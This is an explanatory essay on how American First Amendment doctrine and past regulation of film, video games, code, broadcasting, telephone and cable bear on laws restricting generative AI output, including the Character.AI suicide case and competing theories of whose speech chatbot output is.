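# What Past Regulation of New Media Predicts for Restrictions on Generative Model Outputs

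## How American courts test a law that restricts speech

A generative model is an AI system that produces text, images, audio or video in answer to a user's request (the prompt). American legislatures have started to regulate what these systems may produce and how people may use the output, for example by banning fake nude pictures of real people. Lawmakers earlier tried to control sexual content on film, radio, television, telephone lines, cable, videotape and the early internet. Courts struck down many of those laws under the First Amendment, the part of the Constitution that bars government from abridging the freedom of speech. Judges now apply the tests from those cases to AI.

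Suppose a state forbids models to produce some kind of output, and a company or a user sues. What will the court ask, and in what order? The Congressional Research Service, in *Freedom of Speech* (2024), a guide that Congress's own research staff wrote for legislators, cautions that the steps vary from case to case. A typical one runs roughly like this:

1. Does the law regulate speech, or only conduct?
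2. If it regulates speech, does that speech belong to one of the few categories that the state may ban?
3. If not, does the law apply because of what the speech says or shows?
4. Which level of scrutiny does the answer call for?
5. Has the government shown a good enough reason and a close enough fit to pass?

The First Amendment restricts only the government, so a provider (the company that offers a model to users) does not violate the Constitution by stopping its model from writing erotica. But an official who coerces the provider into doing so may well violate it.

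### From prompt to output

A text model splits the prompt into short pieces of words and computes how probable each possible next piece is, using billions of numbers (the weights) fixed during training. The software draws one piece, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Many image generators start from random noise and remove it over a series of steps, each guided by the prompt. These processes usually involve chance, so one prompt can give two users different results, and no employee writes or approves either of them. The provider influences the results by choosing the training data, training the model to refuse certain requests, and filtering prompts and results.

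Every prompt to a hosted model passes through machines the provider controls, so the provider can block a request, ask for proof of age, keep a log or close an account. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the files, run them at home, remove the filters and train the refusals away. The provider cannot take the files back. A law that orders providers to prevent an output therefore has an obvious target when the model is hosted. For open weights, the state has to regulate either the user or the decision to publish the files.

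### Speech and its exceptions

Judges read "speech" broadly to include photographs, films, video games, a platform's choice of which posts to carry, and conduct that conveys a message, such as burning a flag at a protest. Governments often argue that their law regulates something else. Colorado barred licensed counsellors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, and described the ban as a rule about treatment. Kaley Chiles, a counsellor who only talks with her clients, sued. In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), eight justices of the Supreme Court held that the law regulated speech when the state applied it to her, regardless of Colorado's label.

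Labels will matter for chatbots too, because plaintiffs and legislators can describe a harmful answer as a defective product. Courts have not resolved whether a chatbot's answer is speech. The first court to face the question said it was "not prepared" to hold that such answers are speech, and the case settled (Daniel Lyons, *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, 2026).

If the output is speech, the state's easiest route is to show that it belongs to an unprotected category. The Congressional Research Service, in *The First Amendment* (2024), lists eight:

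| Category | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Obscenity | Sexual material that fails the three-part *Miller* test |
| Defamation | Certain false statements of fact about a person; a public figure must also prove that the speaker knew of the falsehood or recklessly disregarded it |
| Fraud | A knowing falsehood about something material, meant to mislead, that the listener relies on or suffers from |
| Incitement | Speech directed to producing imminent lawless action, and likely to produce it |
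| Fighting words | Insults likely to provoke an average person to retaliate; the Supreme Court has upheld no government action on this ground since 1942 |
| True threats | A serious expression of intent to commit violence, by a speaker who at least ignored a substantial risk that others would take it that way |
| Speech integral to crime | Soliciting a crime, for example, or offering illegal material |
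| Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) | Images of real children in sexual conduct |

The Supreme Court rarely adds to the list of unprotected categories of speech. It refused to add violent entertainment and depictions of animal cruelty, and in *Chiles* it refused to let Colorado combine several older traditions into a new category for substandard professional advice. A legislature therefore cannot remove First Amendment protection from AI output by declaring it harmful. Even within an unprotected category, the state may not favour some messages over others. In 1992 the Court struck down a St. Paul ordinance that, as the state courts read it, punished only those fighting words that insulted people on grounds such as race or religion.

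Several entries in the table depend on what the speaker knew or intended, which makes them hard to apply to a model. If a chatbot invents an embezzlement conviction for a real accountant, the statement is false and damaging, but a defamation claim also requires someone to be at fault. It is unclear whether that is the provider, who never saw the sentence, or the user, who asked an innocent question. *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability* (Lyons, 2026) accepts that the First Amendment permits a defamation claim here and treats the identity of the speaker as a separate problem. A statute that borrows one of these categories still has to specify whose state of mind counts.

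### Content and the levels of scrutiny

Most speech falls outside the table, and there the court looks at what triggers the law. A limit on loudspeaker volume in a park is content-neutral because it applies equally to a sermon and a guitar solo. A ban on political songs in the park is content-based. A ban on songs against the mayor also discriminates by viewpoint, which courts almost never allow. Colorado's law discriminated by viewpoint as applied to Chiles, because it let her support a client through a gender transition but not help a client who wanted to reverse one.

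Sunstein (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment*, sorts AI laws into the same three groups and thinks they can raise serious constitutional questions when they affect human speakers or audiences. Output restrictions are nearly always content-based, because it is hard to forbid an output without describing its content. Lyons expects courts to treat bans on non-obscene pornography or pro-anorexia messages as content-based, and to be more lenient toward rules about data collection, privacy or disclosure.

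The test depends on the kind of law. Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to content-based laws, which requires the state to prove that the law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. Alameda County in California forbade people to watch "sideshows", street gatherings where drivers perform stunts, from within 200 feet. In *Garcia v. County of Alameda* (2025), the Ninth Circuit agreed that public safety was a compelling interest but found that the county already had less restrictive ways to protect it.

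Intermediate scrutiny, the usual test for content-neutral laws and limits on advertising, is milder than strict scrutiny. The law must serve an important government interest and may not burden substantially more speech than necessary. For example, a city can cap the volume at a park bandshell without proving that a less restrictive rule would have failed. Courts apply rational-basis review to laws that restrict only unprotected speech, and uphold such a law if they can conceive of any reasonable ground for it.

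The choice among these tests often settles the case. In 2023 Texas ordered commercial websites to check visitors' ages if more than a third of their material was sexual and harmful to minors. A district court applied strict scrutiny and blocked the law, partly because the state could instead encourage parents to install filtering software. The federal appeals court applied rational-basis review and sided with Texas. The Supreme Court, in *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025), applied intermediate scrutiny and also sided with Texas. Under that test, the state did not have to choose the least restrictive tool, even though filters might work as well or better.

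Justice Thomas, writing for the majority, counted only one speech case in which a law had triggered strict scrutiny and survived, a 2010 decision on material support for foreign terrorist organisations. Justice Kagan, dissenting, thought the Texas law might well have survived it too, so the justices disagree about how hard the test is to pass.

The level of scrutiny also determines how strong the state's evidence must be. In 1968 the Supreme Court doubted that science supported New York's finding that sexual magazines harm minors, but it upheld the state's limit on selling them to minors because no demanding test applied. In 2011 the Court applied strict scrutiny to California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, and refused to defer to the legislature's view of competing psychological studies. A state that acts on early, disputed research about chatbots and teenagers should expect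 the same scrutiny and lack of deference if its law depends on what the chatbot says.

### Laws that reach too far or say too little

Under the overbreadth doctrine, courts strike down a law, even one with a legitimate aim, if it forbids a substantial amount of protected speech relative to its lawful reach. In 2010, the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that made it a crime to sell depictions of animal cruelty, because the law could also cover ordinary hunting videos.

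A law can also be vague, meaning that people cannot tell what it forbids or that officials can enforce it as they please. The usual example is a city ordinance that made it a crime to gather on the sidewalk and behave in a way "annoying" to passers-by. Different things annoy different people, so the ordinance set no standard.

Concern about the chilling effect, the tendency of people to give up lawful speech rather than risk legal trouble, underlies both doctrines. For example, a shopkeeper may stop selling a sex-education manual because the statute might cover it, even though no prosecutor has contacted him. A provider can react the same way at far greater scale, because one cautious change to a hosted model's filter can remove a lawful kind of answer for every user at once.

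Challengers can ask a court to strike down a whole law (a facial challenge) or object only to its use against them (an as-applied challenge). Chiles brought an as-applied challenge. She conceded that Colorado could ban physical techniques such as electric shocks, and asked only that the state not apply its law to her conversations.

Facial challenges have become harder to win. When trade associations challenged Florida and Texas laws on social media moderation, the Supreme Court sent both cases back because neither appeals court had done the full analysis that such a challenge requires, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024). A court must now determine everything the law covers, test each kind of application, and strike the law down only if its unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones.

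That burden is heavy for anyone challenging a broad AI statute, because one definition of "generative AI" might cover a companion chatbot, a translation tool and an image editor, and the challenger would have to account for all of them. The task is easier when a requirement raises the same problem wherever it applies. The Ninth Circuit applied this reasoning in 2024 against part of a California online privacy law.

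### Why many laws stop before trial

Because a lawsuit can take years, a challenger often asks for a preliminary injunction, a court order that bars the government from enforcing the law while the case goes on. The challenger must show that it is likely to win, that it would suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardships is in its favour, and that the order would benefit the public.

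Courts commonly observe that whether a speech challenger is likely to win will often decide whether it gets a preliminary injunction, and the Seventh Circuit repeated this in *Higher Society of Ind., Inc. v. Tippecanoe Cty*. A challenger who is likely to win also tends to be able to show irreparable harm, because courts treat even a brief loss of speech rights as irreparable. The Eighth Circuit applied that rule in a case about picketing.

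The burden of proof also helps challengers. Once they plausibly claim that the law infringes their speech, the government must justify the restriction, even at this early stage, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Montana explained in *Cox v. McLean* (2014). A content-based law must also survive strict scrutiny, so it is close to defeat from the start of the case.

The order is provisional but can last for years. In 1998 Congress made it a crime to post material harmful to minors on the web for commercial purposes. A district court blocked enforcement soon afterwards, and the Supreme Court left that order in place in 2004, when the factual record was more than five years old.

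In June 2025 the Supreme Court held that federal courts may not issue injunctions broader than needed to give the plaintiffs complete relief, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. CASA, Inc. and Nationwide Injunctions During the Second Trump Administration*. If one company wins an injunction against an AI law, the state may therefore still be able to enforce the law against a competitor that did not sue.

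### Why sexual content is the test case, and where it misleads

Restrictions on sexual material have reached the Supreme Court in one medium after another, more consistently than restrictions on any other subject. The Court ruled on books in 1957, magazines in 1968, recorded telephone messages in 1989, the web in 1997 and 2004, cable channels in 2000 and the web again in 2025. Because legislators had much the same goal each time, mostly to keep the material from children, while the medium changed, these cases are about as close to a controlled comparison as constitutional law offers.

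The Court rejected the laws that in its view cut adults off from lawful material, but it upheld the 1968 limit on sales to minors and the 2025 age check. These rulings only partly support the claim in *AI + 1A* (Barthold, 2026), a paper from the advocacy group TechFreedom, that the alarm over AI is the latest in a long line of panics over new communications technologies.

Obscenity is so far the only category of speech in which the Court lets legislatures draw one line for adults and another for minors, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites* (2025). That rule does not carry over to other AI harms. California copied the structure of such a law for violent video games and lost in court. Obscenity restrictions also have a long history, with English prosecutions in the 18th century and statutes in most American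 states by the end of the Civil War. A ban on chatbot medical advice or election fakes would need separate historical support.

The older cases also differ in their facts, since most involved someone who offered finished material to many customers, while a model makes a new item for one person who asked for it. The Supreme Court has also shown that it will limit a precedent to the technology of its day. In *Paxton* it read *Reno v. ACLU*, the 1997 decision against Congress's first ban on indecent material online, as a ruling about an internet with 40 million users and little video. A state defending an AI law can make the same argument about any case decided before chatbots existed.

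## Whether the output of a new technology counts as speech

Governments facing a new medium have often begun by claiming that it does not carry speech. If a court agrees, the demanding tests for speech restrictions don't apply, and the state needs only a conceivable reason for its rule. American judges accepted this claim about film and early video games, but later judges rejected it for both. For computer code, courts have distinguished what a program expresses from what it does. The leading decision on chatbots, a trial court order from May 2025, left open whether their output is speech.

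### Film and video games

In 1913 Ohio set up a board of censors and barred theatres from showing any film the board had not approved as moral, educational, or amusing and harmless. A distributor sued under the free-speech clause of the Ohio Constitution, since the First Amendment did not yet bind the states. In *Mutual Film Corp. v. Industrial Commission of Ohio* (1915) the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law. Justice McKenna called film exhibition "a business, pure and simple, originated and conducted for profit", and classed it with the theatre and the circus. He accepted that films conveyed ideas, but he thought their appeal to mixed audiences, including children, made them more capable of evil and gave the state more reason to inspect them before they were shown.

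The Court changed its position 37 years later, in *Burstyn v. Wilson* (1952). New York had revoked the licence of *The Miracle*, an Italian film about a peasant woman who believes she is carrying a holy child, because officials found it sacrilegious. The justices unanimously ruled for the distributor. They reasoned that publishers also sell books for profit and that entertainment can carry ideas. They said that film's capacity for harm might justify some controls but did not put it outside the First Amendment. They also warned that films would not necessarily get the same rules as books, because each medium has its own problems. Censorship boards continued with narrower powers, and Maryland's operated until 1981.

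Video games went through a similar reversal. In 1982 a federal judge hearing a challenge to New York City's licensing limits on coin-operated games ruled that a video game was pure entertainment, like pinball, chess or baseball, and conveyed no information. The highest court in Massachusetts found in 1983, on the evidence it had, that any ideas a game expressed were inconsequential. By 2001 games had plots and characters. That year Judge Richard Posner of the Seventh Circuit compared them with violent literature from the *Odyssey* onward and ordered an injunction against an Indianapolis limit on violent arcade games.

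The 2005 California law that took the question to the Supreme Court set fines of up to $1,000 for selling or renting a violent game to a minor, and it required a large "18" on the box. It covered games in which the player could kill, maim, dismember or sexually assault the image of a human being, if they also met three conditions that the drafters adapted from obscenity law. The game had to appeal to a deviant or morbid interest of minors, offend community standards of what is suitable for them, and have no serious value for them.

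In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Court struck down California's law by seven votes to two. Justice Scalia wrote that games qualify as speech because they communicate ideas through characters, dialogue, plot and music, and through the player's interaction with a virtual world. California argued that this interaction made games different because the player commits the violence on screen. Scalia replied that children had been choosing the plot in choose-your-own-adventure books since 1969. He also noted that violence in children's stories was as old as the Grimms' fairy tales, so the state had no tradition of restricting it that could justify a new exception. The Court therefore applied strict scrutiny. The state's studies found a correlation with aggression but did not show that games caused it, and the measured effects were about as large as those of cartoons,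 which California had not restricted.

Justice Alito, joined by Chief Justice Roberts, voted against the law only because he found it too vague. He thought the majority assumed too quickly that a new interactive technology is just like the old ones, and he wanted the Court to allow for effects that become apparent only with time. States defending chatbot laws have good reason to cite his opinion.

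In both film and video games, early judges looked at the commercial setting, such as a ticket booth or a coin slot, and later judges looked at what reached the audience. The games had also changed. Those of 1982 had hardly any story, so the first rulings may have been right about them. Chatbots have produced fluent prose from the beginning, so a similar ruling about them could not be defended that way. If judges follow the precedent of film and games, a flat ruling that a chatbot's text is not speech is unlikely to last.

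### Computer code

Courts treated code differently because a program also makes a machine do something. In the 1990s, federal export rules required a licence to post encryption software online, and two professors who wanted to publish theirs sued. One of them won in the Ninth Circuit in 1999, although the court later withdrew the opinion. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit compared source code, the form of a program that people write and read, to a musical score, because most people cannot read it but those who can read it use it to exchange ideas. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but it called for only intermediate scrutiny because the rules dealt with what the code could do.

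*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) concerned a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs, which a magazine editor had posted online despite a federal ban on distributing such tools. The Second Circuit accepted that code is speech when one programmer sends it to another. It still upheld the ban, because the ban targeted the program's ability to unlock discs.

A year earlier, the same court had considered a program that gave customers signals to buy and sell currency futures. The company that sold it urged them to obey the signals without second-guessing. The judges held that the signals were not protected speech, because they were meant to bypass the customer's own judgement. This is probably the closest old precedent for a chatbot whose user simply follows its instructions, but it would not cover an answer that the user reads and weighs.

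In February 2026 the Third Circuit went further in separating function from expression. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files that let anyone with a 3D printer make an untraceable plastic pistol. In 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to give such files to residents without a manufacturer's licence. The company argued that all code is speech. Writing for the court in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, Judge Krause (2026) rejected that argument and held that the First Amendment does not cover purely functional code with no expressive purpose or use. She pointed out that robbing a bank is an excellent way to teach bank robbery, but that this gives nobody a right to do it. She also found a musical score a poor comparison for code, because a score has no purely functional use.

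Under Krause's test a court has to look at:

- the technical nature of the code;
- how people use it;
- who is communicating with whom;
- what the code is for;
- what, if anything, it communicates.

Defense Distributed lost because its complaint lumped plain text files together with files ready for a printer and did not show what any of them expressed. The trial judge had invited the company to add those facts, but it declined. The Third Circuit therefore never decided whether New Jersey's ban is constitutional. In its petition to the Supreme Court, filed in August 2026, Defense Distributed (2026) contends that the ruling created a split among the appeals courts and asks whether the First Amendment covers communicative code "without more".

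The code cases matter most for two parts of AI that a human reader never sees, the weights of an open-weight model and the commands an AI agent sends to websites and other software. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argued in a 2024 *Lawfare* article that there is no general First Amendment right to distribute weights, because people run them and do not read them. *Intentionally Unintentional* (Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison, 2025) adds that a model is not made of code. A publisher of weights would do much better under *Junger*, where the possibility of expressive use was enough, than under Krause's test, which would require proof of actual expressive use. As for agents' commands, the judges in *Corley* said that communication addressed to a computer is never protected, so a state could regulate an agent's actions while the text it shows its user remained speech.

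### The order in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, spent months talking to chatbots on Character.AI, an app that lets users chat with invented characters. He died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October for negligence, defective design and other wrongs. The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words.

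Conway decided one preliminary point for the company. It could invoke the rights of its users, just as the Supreme Court had let a beer vendor argue for the young men to whom Oklahoma forbade her to sell. She then asked whether those users had been receiving speech. The company said that talking to its characters was like talking to characters in a video game or to people on social media. Conway answered that the similarity had to be explained. In *Brown* the Court had said what games have in common with books and plays, whereas the defendants "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech". (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of text model described earlier.)

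Conway drew on Justice Barrett's concurring opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court's case on social media moderation. Barrett distinguished an algorithm that carries out a platform owner's decision to exclude a message from an AI tool that the owner tells to remove "hateful" posts. She questioned whether any human being makes an expressive choice in the second case. Conway thought Character.AI's output looked more like the second case and was "not prepared" to hold that it was speech "at this stage". Her use of Barrett's opinion is open to criticism, because Barrett was asking whether a platform speaks when it removes posts. Character.AI was relying on its users' right to read, which need not depend on anyone at the company making a choice.

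The order left open whether chatbot output is speech, though it is often reported as ruling that it is not. Eric Goldman's blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* stresses the words "at this stage", which left the company free to argue the point again with evidence. Conway did not choose a level of scrutiny, and a trial judge's order does not bind other courts.

Conway's treatment of product liability may prove more useful to plaintiffs. Courts have generally refused to treat ideas and words as products, including those in violent films and in the game Dungeons & Dragons. Conway followed that rule and let the product claims proceed only to the extent that they concerned the app's design. Garcia had complained that the app did not confirm users' ages, offered no way to report problems, gave its characters human mannerisms and did not let users screen out indecent content.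 A court that accepts this approach can hear a case about a chatbot without deciding whether the chatbot's output is speech. The approach is harder to apply to the complaint about human mannerisms, since a character's mannerisms consist largely of what it says.

No higher court reviewed the order. FIRE, a free-speech group that criticised it, notes in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* that a federal defendant has no automatic right to appeal immediately when a judge refuses to dismiss a case. In January 2026 the parties agreed to settle. The judge dismissed the lawsuit and gave them 90 days to finish the deal or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Nolan (2026) reported in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* that the companies had also agreed "in principle" to end several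 similar suits.

Navaroli (2026) found in *Does AI Have Speech Rights?* that, as of July, American courts had given no definitive guidance on whether AI output counts as speech. Two other cases may provide it. In one, the widow of a man killed in a mass shooting at Florida State University says that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. She has asked a federal court to reject OpenAI's First Amendment defence, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. In the other, the activist Robby Starbuck is suing Google for defamation over false statements by its AI. Google failed to have the case dismissed in July, Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reported.

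### Whose speech it might be

The chatbot itself has no rights. Conway made this point in a footnote, citing a 1983 appeals court decision that Blackie, a cat whose owners said he could talk, was not a person. The main question is whose rights are at stake when a chatbot's output is restricted, which Rozenshtein raised in a 2023 article, *ChatGPT and the First Amendment: Whose Rights Are We Talking About?* Scholars have proposed the reader's, the company's and the user's, and some have answered that no one's are.

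Protection for the reader has the most support in case law. In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson considered the rights of a model's creators but gave more weight to its users' rights to listen and to speak. Barthold relies on *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), in which the Court struck down a rule that the post office hold communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee returned a card requesting it. The Court held that the rule violated the addressee's rights. For laws that regulate the model rather than the reader, Barthold cites *Smith v. California* (1959). There the Court refused to let Los Angeles punish a bookseller for an obscene book regardless of what he knew, because booksellers who feared punishment would stock fewer lawful books and the public would lose access to them. Lyons gives the modern examples of a patient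 asking about a diagnosis and a tenant asking about her rights.

The reply is that all of those readers were reading what a person had written. An essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in 2026 observes that nobody has a constitutional right to enjoy construction noise or whale song, and that a court has refused to recognise a right to listen to captive monkeys. It also cites *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), where the Supreme Court required people who claim a right to listen to show a concrete injury involving specific speakers. Krause's opinion raises a related problem for the argument that output is speech because it is information. Courts protect an encyclopedia of mushrooms, but she noted that they do not protect aeronautical charts, which convey a great deal of information, because pilots use them like a compass.

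Most chatbot answers look more like the encyclopedia. The Knight essay adds that listeners can usually find the human originals a model learned from, but a model can also write an explanation that no person has written, fitted to one reader's question. If the right to listen depends on a human author, the state could ban a chatbot's paragraph even when it could not ban the identical paragraph in a library book. *Lamont* does not settle whether the right depends on a human author, since the Chinese magazine in that case had human editors, but the Court's reasoning focused on the American who wanted to read it.

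Protection for the company rests on *Moody*, where Justice Kagan wrote for the majority that a platform engages in expression when it compiles other people's posts into its own feed under its own standards, much as a newspaper editor or parade organiser does. Barthold applies this to AI firms, which select training data, set the model's objectives and shape its guardrails. Some firms now publish long documents on how a model should handle politically contested topics, and these look much like editorial policy.

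But Kagan set aside "feeds whose algorithms respond solely to how users act online". Thayer's *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment* (2026), a paper for the America First Policy Institute, argues that this describes chatbots, which mainly respond to prompts. That goes too far, because the same prompt gets different answers from differently trained models. Still, most outputs don't reflect a decision anyone at the company made about the subject, and Barrett's question applies most strongly to those. At a Congressional Internet Caucus Academy panel in September (2026), Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center rejected both extremes and accepted that some of what developers do is expressive. Trial judges are making similar distinctions for social media. In August a federal court in San Jose refused requests by several large technology companies, and Techdirt's *Federal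 Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) reads the ruling, with dismay, as protecting a platform's decision to block speech but not its decision to recommend it.

Under the editorial theory, a chatbot's words are the company's own speech, so the company could also be liable for any libel in them. The Third Circuit used similar reasoning in 2024 when it treated TikTok's recommendations as the company's own expression and therefore denied it the federal immunity for material that other people post. This risk may be why Character.AI argued from its users' rights and did not claim to be the speaker.

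A third group of arguments starts from the user, who speaks with the help of a model much as a photographer does with a camera. In 1884 the Supreme Court held that a photograph of Oscar Wilde had a human author, because the photographer had posed him and chosen the costume and draperies. The Knight essay turns that precedent into a test for speech, borrowed from the Copyright Office and based on how much a person contributed and how predictably the output followed. A journalist who uses AI to tighten her own article passes this test. An artist who selects and arranges hundreds of generated images is protected for the selection and arrangement. The test excludes a campaign operative who tells a swarm of agents to produce and post thousands of attack messages but contributes to none of them.

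Copyright is a doubtful model here. It rewards authorship, while the First Amendment also protects people who pass on words they did not write, such as a volunteer handing out somebody else's leaflet. Under the Knight test, a person who asks for a poem in one line and posts it under her own name might not count as a speaker. States also use the tool comparison to defend restrictions. Minnesota, for example, defends its ban on nudification (altering an image so that a real person appears undressed) partly as a rule about a tool.

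That leaves the position that nobody is speaking. In *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024), Peter Salib considers three possible speakers and rejects each. The model has no rights, the company does not know or endorse what its system will produce, since the system can produce almost anything, and the user does not speak by receiving an answer to a question. Atkinson and colleagues reach the same conclusion by arguing that speech requires intention, and a model predicts likely words without meaning anything by them. If there is no speech, they add, there can be no right to hear it. They found no binding American precedent that protects anything made without a person's significant, intentional involvement. They limit their claim to general-purpose models and allow that some protection may attach where a developer directs a model to produce a particular output.

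A German court started from the same premise in June 2026 and used it to rule against Google. According to Navaroli, the judges found that Google's AI summaries were the result of an algorithm and expressed nobody's conviction, and they held Google liable for the false statements in the summaries.

Lyons replies that courts have never required a human author at the moment of utterance. They protect anonymous and corporate speech, and in *Brown* they protected scenes that a player and a program produce together. The threshold for speech is low enough to include recipes, instruction manuals and drug prices. He argues that if burning a flag is speech because onlookers grasp a message, it would be odd to exclude words that answer a question. His argument from *Brown* is strong but less complete than it looks, because people had written the game's characters and dialogue beforehand. The concern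 about government power carries more weight. If output is never speech, a legislature could forbid chatbots to criticise the governor and defend the law as product regulation. Barthold bases his case on that danger, and a theory that cannot rule out such a law will have trouble getting five votes on the Supreme Court.

### What each theory would let a state forbid

None of the theories would protect output in an unprotected category, such as obscenity or a true threat. They differ on whether lawful but unwelcome material would be protected.

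| If the right belongs to | The state could most easily forbid | The state would need strong reasons to forbid |
|---|---|---|
| The reader | Output that no person reads, such as an agent's commands to other software | Any answer that an adult seeks, including bad advice and extremist argument |
| The company | Output that reflects no editorial decision, especially from a model without guardrails | Rules that tell a provider which views its model must or must not express |
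| The user | Mass automated posting that nobody directs or reviews | Text and images that a person shapes and publishes |
| Nobody | Almost any output, on any conceivable reason | A person's later decision to quote or publish the output |

Whether a law could forbid chatbots to declare love to users under 18 depends on the theory a court adopts. If the output is nobody's speech, the law stands. If the output is the provider's editorial expression, the law is vulnerable where the provider deliberately wrote an affectionate character, and less so where the affection emerged from training. A court that starts from the reader's right to receive speech would apply strict scrutiny because the law is content-based, subject to any narrower rights it recognizes for minors. The theory that the output is the user's speech gives little basis for a challenge, because the teenager did not write the declaration.

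Salib's main concern is that states should be able to pass safety rules, such as a ban on detailed instructions for making a nerve agent, without meeting strict scrutiny, and his theory allows this. Under the other theories, the state would have to justify the ban in court, where it might well win given the interest at stake. Oddly, the editorial theory would give a developer that published an uncensored model on principle a stronger claim to protection than a company that trained its model to refuse but whose filters failed. That company could hardly call the instructions its own message.

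The companies' choice of argument will therefore depend on the law they are fighting. They can claim to be editors when they challenge a rule on political answers. When they are sued for damages over a false or dangerous answer, they have strong reason to avoid that claim and assert their readers' rights instead, as Character.AI did.

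## Whether some media get weaker protection: broadcasting, telephone and cable

A court can accept that a medium carries speech and still let the government regulate it more heavily than books or newspapers. The Supreme Court has allowed this for radio and broadcast television since 1969, when it wrote that "differences in the characteristics of new media" justify different First Amendment standards. A state defending an AI law can quote that line, but it will also have to identify the characteristic of a chatbot that justifies a different standard. The justices allowed heavier regulation of broadcasting on the grounds that frequencies are scarce, programmes enter the home uninvited, and children can easily hear them. Governments gave the same reasons for regulating speech on the telephone and cable, and mostly lost.

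### Scarce frequencies

Two radio stations on the same frequency in the same area interfere with each other, so since 1927 a federal agency has decided who may transmit. By the 1960s that agency, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), also enforced a "fairness doctrine", which required stations to cover public controversies and air the opposing side. It ordered a Pennsylvania station to give the writer Fred Cook time to answer a personal attack on him. Broadcasters argued that the First Amendment let them air what they liked on their own frequencies and keep everyone else off.

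The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that argument in *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* (1969). It reasoned that if 100 people want licences and there are only 10 frequencies, the government has to turn 90 away. The ten who get licences therefore have no constitutional right to a monopoly, and the government can make them share. The Court put the rights of viewers and listeners above those of broadcasters. It also found that frequencies were still scarce. In the ten largest markets, broadcasters had taken or applied for all 40 commercial channels in the better television band and 44 of the 45 in the other.

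*Red Lion* supports censorship less than its reputation suggests. The FCC's order required a station to air another speaker, and the Court said that it would face more serious questions if the agency stopped a station from carrying a programme. The justices also declined to decide whether "economic scarcity", meaning a market that can support only a few stations, would justify the same control. They said they would reconsider the fairness doctrine if it made stations avoid controversial topics. The FCC later concluded that it did, and dropped the doctrine in 1987.

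### An afternoon broadcast

At about two on a Tuesday afternoon in 1973, a New York radio station owned by the Pacifica Foundation played "Filthy Words", a twelve-minute monologue by the comedian George Carlin. The host warned listeners about the language and suggested that anyone who might be offended come back in 15 minutes. A man who heard the monologue in his car with his young son complained. The FCC issued an order declaring that it could have punished the station. It put the order in the station's licence file, where it might count against the station at renewal.

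The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the order by five votes to four in *FCC v. Pacifica Foundation* (1978). The FCC had listed scarcity among its reasons, but the majority relied on two others. The first was that broadcasts reach people at home, where a warning at the start does not protect listeners who tune in later. Justice Stevens compared telling an offended listener to switch off to telling the victim of an assault to run away after the first blow. The second reason was that radio is within reach of children too young to read, whereas a bookseller can refuse to serve a child.

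Stevens described the ruling as narrow. He compared the broadcast to a nuisance, a "right thing in the wrong place", so the hour and the likely audience mattered. Justice Powell, whose vote the majority needed, noted that the station could still play the monologue late in the evening. But the ruling let the government restrict broadcast material well outside the usual unprotected categories, since the words were neither obscene nor arousing.

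Many scholars think *Pacifica* was wrongly decided. Samaha (2010), in *The Story of FCC v. Pacifica Foundation*, writes that the result probably seems ridiculous to most people who teach the case, and calls the evidence for the FCC's child-protection mission questionable. The Supreme Court has never overruled *Pacifica*. It had an opportunity to do so in a 2012 case involving television networks, but ruled for the networks because the FCC had not given them fair notice of its rules.

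### Telephone sex lines

In 1983 Sable Communications, a Los Angeles company, began selling recorded sexual messages over Pacific Bell's telephone network. In 1988 Congress banned both obscene and indecent messages on interstate commercial lines. A district court upheld the ban on obscene messages and blocked the ban on indecent ones, and the U.S. Supreme Court affirmed both rulings in *Sable Communications v. FCC* (1989).

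The government relied on *Pacifica*, but the U.S. Supreme Court called it an "emphatically narrow" decision about a medium that can surprise people in their homes, and noted that it had not involved a total ban. A telephone message reaches only someone who dials the number. Congress undoubtedly had an interest in protecting children, but it had cut adults off from lawful messages without showing that milder measures would fail. The FCC had already designed such measures, including access codes and payment by credit card.

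Congress replaced the ban with a rule requiring telephone companies that bill for such services to block them until a subscriber asks for access in writing. Two federal appeals courts upheld the rule. The telephone industry thus kept full First Amendment protection but still had to follow a rule to protect children.

### Utah and Miami against cable

Early cable companies sold a basic package and, for an extra monthly fee, channels such as Home Box Office (HBO) that showed uncut films. In 1981 Utah made it a crime, punishable by up to a year in jail, to knowingly send "pornographic or indecent" material to cable subscribers. The definition of indecency covered nude and partly nude figures. Cable companies sued ten days before the law was due to take effect, and Judge Bruce Jenkins of the U.S. District Court for the District of Utah blocked it.

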